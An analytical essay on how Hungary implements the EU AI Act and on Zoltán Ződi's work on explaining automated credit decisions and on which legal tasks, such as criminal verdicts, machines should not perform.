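Many of the Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently" transparent and have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Companies will look to soft law (guidelines, standards and codes that are not binding legislation) to learn what these terms mean in practice. Szolnoki said the Hungarian government wanted to legislate only where it had to and "use soft law for most things". Ződi thought compliance would inevitably centre on soft law because regulating through binding law alone is unworkable.

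Ebers is more hopeful about the same instruments. He thinks that, together with the Commission's power to amend parts of the Act, they could make it truly risk-based, with duties that match the actual danger. The Commission could remove harmless uses from the high-risk list, weigh benefits as well as harms and ask for better evidence. Its guidelines could also spare predictable software some of the burdens meant for machine learning. The Act's rules on training data, for instance, apply only to systems that learn from data, and human oversight has to be proportionate to a system's risks and autonomy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association supported the research, though Ebers states that the views are his own.

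His proposals address the complaint that the Act treats dissimilar systems the same way. They do much less to protect rights. He himself argues that a risk-based approach is poorly suited to protecting rights, and making the Act more consistently risk-based would not change that.

Soft law also creates a problem for Ződi. If standards bodies decide what counts as an acceptable selection ratio, engineers will answer the legal questions that he says engineering cannot answer. He had asked who makes the rules built into platforms' code and whether the political community has a say in them. The same questions apply to technical standards for AI, but the Institute for Legal Studies report does not record him raising them.

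He was more critical of the way the EU adds one digital law to another. "We don't think through the relationship between the rules," he said, and he warned that even small changes become difficult to make. Ebers gives examples. Data protection law and the AI Act both require human involvement in certain decisions, but under different conditions. A manufacturer that puts AI into a machine must keep one set of records under the EU's machinery rules and another under the AI Act. Several authorities might fine a company for the same conduct. Ebers expects Commission guidelines to reduce the confusion. Ződi says part of the work falls to legal scholars, who would have to organize the changing rules and examine them critically.

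Transparency rules may not help the public much either. Ződi warned that the duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build other products, could produce a "sea of data" that ordinary people cannot analyse. Researchers and civil society groups would have to interpret it for them, but they would need access first, and much of this information may never reach the public. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, includes a documentation form. According to the Képviselői Információs Szolgálat, the form indicates which information goes to the EU's AI Office, to national authorities and to companies building on the model.

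### Hungary's authorities and the 2026 changes

Hungary implemented the Act through Act LXXV of 2025 and a government decree of 31 October 2025. In *AI laws and regulation in Hungary*, the law firm CMS finds no departure from the EU rules in either. They mainly name authorities, set procedures and convert the maximum fines into forints. The draft decree that Szolnoki discussed in September set the highest fine, for prohibited practices, at 13.3 billion forints.

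| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| National Accreditation Authority | Approves and monitors the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments |
| Minister responsible for enterprise development | Acts as market surveillance authority: investigates AI systems and imposes fines |
| Hungarian National Bank | Supervises high-risk AI that financial institutions use in their services |
| Hungarian Artificial Intelligence Council | Advises, without power to decide cases |

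The AI Act requires these authorities to act independently and impartially, yet Hungary gave the main one to a government minister whose job is to help businesses grow. This matters for Ződi's point about the public sector, because if most high-risk systems do belong to public bodies, one part of the state will often be checking another. Spain's supervisory agency also belongs to a ministry, and critics in Italy saw their country's decision to rely on government agencies as a danger to human rights. Ireland, by contrast, had spread the work over 15 existing authorities by September 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a company that disagrees with a Hungarian authority's decision has no internal appeal and must go to the administrative courts.

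Herman argues that Hungary relies more on official control and formal compliance than on soft law, despite what Szolnoki had promised. She also believes that human supervision of AI often exists only on paper. Both points are consistent with Ződi's fear of box-ticking, but Herman worked from laws, policy documents and other scholars' writing and observed no inspections. CMS notes that the Hungarian authorities had not yet established a body of practice or guidance.

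The high-risk rules may also start later than planned. They were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the type of system, according to the Council of the EU. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start depend on whether standards and other guidance were ready. The latest dates would be December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament adopted its first-reading position on the amending regulation on 16 June 2026, less than seven weeks before the first of the original dates (*Az Európai Parlament álláspontja*, 2026). The proposal supports Ződi's view that compliance would depend on soft law, since the Commission treated the binding duties as hard to apply until the standards existed.

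## Explaining machine decisions and choosing which legal work machines may do

Most of the AI Act's duties apply before anyone uses a system, but people usually want an explanation after a system has turned them down. Ződi wrote about such explanations in a 2022 article on explainability and legal reasoning, published in English and Hungarian. In a 2025 article on chatbots, he asked which legal work people should give to machines.

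A man might apply for a €5,000 loan on a lender's website and receive a refusal within seconds, after software scores his application. If no employee has looked at his file, this is an automated decision, one that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement.

### An overloaded word

Ethical codes and policy papers had demanded "explainable" algorithms for years, and Ződi thought the term had become "semantically overloaded". Someone refused a loan might want to know how the lender's whole system works, which data it used, or why it refused him in particular. The decision may be hard to explain because the system is secret or complex, or because it relies on a statistical link that makes no intuitive sense, for instance if people who apply at night repay less often. He may want the explanation so that he can do better next time, challenge the refusal, or check that the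 lender treated him properly.

Ződi proposes using "explainability" only for individual automated decisions, especially those of systems that learn from data. For whole systems and secret methods he prefers "transparency", the term platform law uses for ranking criteria. "Accountability" means that a human answers for the result. He treats fairness and non-discrimination separately from these terms because they concern the content of a decision, and a lender could explain a refusal that was still discriminatory.

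The narrow definition clarifies what the applicant can ask for. But, as with the council's hiring software, even a good explanation of one refusal cannot show a gap between groups.

Ződi points to "algorithmic aversion" as a reason why lenders should explain automated decisions, even though private companies have often been free to refuse customers without giving reasons. People forgive a judge or doctor who follows the proper procedure and gets it wrong, but they do not forgive a machine. They also resent the sharp numerical cutoffs that software applies, although they might accept equally arbitrary ones from a person.

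### Comparing software with a judge

The narrow definition lets Ződi compare machine explanations with the reasons judges give. A judge chooses between possible outcomes and gives reasons for the choice. The rules are in ordinary language, so the parties can argue about their meaning. The judge turns the evidence into a believable story, interpreting the facts and the rule in light of each other. The judge writes the judgment for the parties, a higher court and people who may face a similar situation later.

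In the lender's software, by contrast, programmers fix the interpretation of any written rule when they code it. The program then compares the applicant's data with data about earlier borrowers. It can place his income in a band, but it cannot decide that the band is unfair to someone who was ill for half the year.

Ződi therefore treats explanation as a kind of translation. The lender turns "able to repay" into data, the software turns the data into a score, and somebody has to turn the score back into ordinary language. Meaning can get lost at each step. He wants the final explanation to match the rule the lender started with, and he lists what it should contain:

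- the setting, including why the lender uses software, what it replaced, and which rules and interests guide it
- the data about the applicant and the outside data, presented so that their use makes a believable story
- the process, step by step, perhaps with pictures

The two versions of the article differ on how closely an explanation should resemble a judgment. The English abstract recommends translating the output into "a proper legal justification" that applies norms to facts. The Hungarian conclusion advises against rigidly copying the form of legal reasoning and suggests separate explanations for different audiences. The Hungarian advice suits the loan example better, because the applicant needs an explanation he can understand more than one that resembles a judgment.

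Ződi also accepts that requiring explanations means losing some of the advantages of software. Software can use more data than a person can and find patterns that nobody would notice, which makes its decisions harder to explain. Where no objective measure can show whether a decision was good, he would give up any method whose results do not fit an ordinary story. This rule is clear for a criminal sentence but less so for a loan. A lender can count how many borrowers fail to repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

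### What EU law now requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Ződi draws three rules from EU law on such decisions: they should be the exception, the person affected must be able to turn to a human, and that person must receive an explanation of the logic. In 2022 he noted that scholars still disagreed about whether the explanation was a legal duty, since the GDPR mentioned it expressly only in its non-binding preamble.

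The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled much of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. If an agency only supplies a number and a lender issues the refusal, each can say the other made the decision. The CJEU held that the scoring itself counts as an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits in principle. According to Michalsons, this applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the German court still had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the practice. In his 2025 article, Ződi asks whether a strong recommendation on credit should count as much as a decision, though the CJEU had already ruled that it does for scores of this kind.

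The other case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), describing every step is not enough either. This counts against Ződi's step-by-step element if a company takes that element literally.

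The CJEU suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the online lender requires 600 points and deducts 20 for each credit account beyond two. The applicant has five accounts and scores 570. If the lender told him only that he had "too many active accounts", he would not know how much they mattered. He would learn more from being told that with three accounts he would have scored 610 and got the loan. He still would not know whether the lender has good reason to count accounts, so Ződi's demand for the rules and interests behind the decision is worth keeping.

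The Austrian case also shows a weakness in requiring a believable story, since a false explanation can be easy to believe. The information Dun & Bradstreet first gave the customer showed a very good credit rating, but the profile it had actually generated treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Ződi's requirement that translation preserve the meaning would rule out such an explanation, but the customer cannot check this by reading the explanation. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Secrecy can therefore limit the explanation of an individual decision, although Ződi wanted to deal with secrecy separately under transparency.

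Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, to make a decision that seriously affects someone. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final choice. Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR already gives the person a right to such an explanation.

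Ződi observes that the three rules he draws from the GDPR are all procedural. They govern how a lender treats people assessed by software, but they do not specify which decisions software should never make.

### What chatbots can do for lawyers

Ződi first approached that question through practical uses. In *Large language models and their possible uses in law*, he and Péter Homoki, a practising lawyer, expected language models to change how lawyers search, draft and sort documents (Homoki and Ződi, 2024). A search program could find passages close in meaning to a question even if they used different words. A model could help with drafting by choosing approved clauses from a firm's own collection and adjusting the grammar. It could also search thousands of contracts for those with unusual liability terms.

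They tested a demonstration chatbot, built on GPT-3.5, for a small law firm. Its instructions contained the firm's telephone number but not its address. When they asked for the firm's contact details, the chatbot gave a precise, real address that was not the firm's. This is a "hallucination", false information that a model presents as fact. The chatbot also answered a question about Hungarian inheritance law correctly but used the wrong Hungarian term, apparently a literal translation from English.

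Homoki and Ződi concluded that such a chatbot was suitable only for marketing. They doubted that it could advise lay people safely, because an experienced lawyer notices when a client is hiding something and asks about it. Yet they wrote that, in general, much more legal work "can (and should) be automated than we are currently comfortable with".

In 2025 Ződi grouped the uses by who benefits and how. Lawyers can work faster, for example by having a chatbot summarise a long file, or they can use it to get ideas and find their bearings in an unfamiliar field. Lay people can get quick, personalised answers from customer service or help with an official procedure. They can also look for ways to handle everyday legal problems on their own, which matters most to those who could never afford a lawyer.

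Hallucination was the main obstacle to all four. By June 2023 a court had fined New York lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds passages in a reliable legal database and the model then writes its answer from them. Ződi explains that this helps but doesn't solve the problem, because if the search finds a hundred passages and the user wants one paragraph, the model still has to choose among them and recognise that one contains the general rule and another the exception. What the model learned in training can also end up in the answer.

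As evidence, he cites a 2024 test of legal research tools by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that retrieval did not eliminate errors. The test measured the products available then, so its results are now dated. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) still lists hallucinations among the challenges, but a lawyer choosing a tool today needs current test results for the relevant country and field of law. Homoki and Ződi had called on lawyers to develop such tests, because no one else could do it for them.

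### Three tests for a legal task

Ződi intended his advice to hold for systems far better than those of 2025, and he says that machines should not make some decisions even if they stop making mistakes. He sorts legal work by three questions: whether the task guides conduct in advance (ex ante) or judges it afterwards (ex post), whether it follows a fixed rule or requires someone to argue about what a norm means, and whether it is a decision that creates rights or duties or some other act.

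| Task | Ex ante or ex post | Rule or argument | Decision or other act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template contract | Ex ante | Mostly rule | Other act, since the parties decide whether to sign |
| Working through a compliance checklist | Ex ante | Rule | Other act |
| Reaching a criminal verdict | Ex post | Argument | Decision |

Machines can most easily do legal work that is rule-based and done in advance (ex ante). Whether they should do it depends mainly on whether the result is a decision. Templates and checklists are therefore good candidates for automation, and verdicts are the clearest example of work that machines should not do.

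A small change can turn one kind of legal task into another. If a client wants a contract to require "reasonable efforts", somebody has to argue about what is reasonable. If an authority's software refuses a licence because one box on the checklist is empty, the check has become a decision, though one that leaves little to argue about.

The loan fits the scheme less well. Refusing it has serious effects, but the lender is predicting repayment rather than judging a past wrong. Ződi's strict ban covers only judging morally charged acts after the event, so the lender could still use software if it followed the rules on automated decisions. The 2025 article is therefore compatible with the 2022 one, in which he called a general ban on machine decisions about people's rights tempting but declined to consider it seriously, adding that it might already be too late.

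### Why a machine should not give the verdict

Ződi first argues that machines have no free will. A judge always has some room for choice, and the reasons explain how the judge used it. A chatbot only appears to choose, because its output comes from probabilities and sometimes deliberate randomness. He connects this with authority. People take a dispute to someone whose decision they will accept even if they lose, not to a small child or a passing stranger. A judgment also sets a standard for the future, and he asks what kind of democracy would let a machine set it instead of the political community or the judges it has authorised.

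The second argument is about language. Words such as "fairness" and "good faith" get their meaning from the practice of a community, and Ződi says that a language model has only texts, without a community or a world. A judge who calls a witness's story unrealistic is comparing it with a lifetime of ordinary experience, but Ződi argues that the same words are statistical material for the model.

Ződi rejects the objection that how a decision is reached does not matter if the result is good. He argues that legal procedure would not contain such detailed safeguards if only the result counted. He adds that people can settle some matters by tossing a coin, but not those with moral stakes. The comparison with a coin does not fit a system that weighs evidence better than chance. But his point about procedure still holds, because a defendant has a right to be heard even when the evidence is overwhelming.

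Another objection is that higher courts often work only from documents, as a chatbot does. Ződi answers that the judge has at some point met the parties' representatives, or at least seen the original papers, and uses a knowledge of life when reading the file. This is a good reason for having a human hear the witnesses, but a weaker one for excluding machines from an appeal about the meaning of a statute, where hardly anyone disputes the facts.

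Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, pose a more serious challenge to Ződi's claim about free will, although they are answering Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that a system without motives cannot give justifying reasons. Slosser and Olsen argue that a decision's justification depends on the quality of the reasons the institution gives for it. A judge's real motives are hidden and may have nothing to do with the law, so a machine's lack of motives does not matter if it can produce reasons as good as a human's. They add that people often invent explanations for their own behavior afterwards, which is one reason the law requires decisions that others can review.

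This considerably weakens the argument from free will, since an appeal court examines the written reasons and cannot look into the judge's mind either. It barely affects the argument from authority, because good reasons do not give their author the power to send anyone to prison. Good written reasons are also not always enough. If the applicant was refused because of his ethnicity, a lawful-sounding paragraph about his accounts would not make the refusal lawful. Slosser and Olsen recognise the danger of persuasive but false explanations and want institutions strong enough to guard against them, whether a human or a machine wrote them.

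### What better models change

Ződi mixes claims about what machines can do with claims about what they are allowed to do. Better models weaken most of the claims about ability. He wrote that chatbots work linearly, without adjusting facts and rules to each other, that they struggle with metaphors, and that they can hardly write for several audiences at once. Current systems can draft an answer, reread the file in light of a rule and revise the draft, and they can explain the same result to a lawyer and to a teenager. He also thought it very unlikely that a machine would ever decide confidently between opposing arguments. That prediction looks weak as a claim about ability, though a confident answer does not necessarily have authority.

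Ződi may be right that errors can never disappear completely, but this proves little. Human judges make errors too, and he observed that people tolerate them.

Ződi's claims about legitimacy do not depend on how well a model performs, since even a perfect score on a test of legal reasoning would not give a machine a mandate to punish. But authority can change, and he admits that people may one day accept a machine's decision without conditions, though he considers this very unlikely in the short term. His argument from democracy also would not rule out a machine that a parliament had authorised to hear minor criminal cases, because the political community would have chosen it. He would need another reason to object, and the right to be heard by another human being might be one, but he does not develop it.

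Ződi sees great dangers in relying on chatbots even to prepare a moral judgment, and he considers this use much more likely than a machine that gives verdicts. Better models increase the danger, because a judge will check a clumsy draft carefully but may sign a fluent one after a quick read. The verdict would still carry the judge's name and authority. Ződi suggests a code of ethics that would specify the purposes, types of case and stages of work for which courts and lawyers may use chatbots, and the checks required. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that such a code could address how strongly a judge draws on the machine's draft. A court could begin to measure this by recording how often its judges depart from the drafts they receive.
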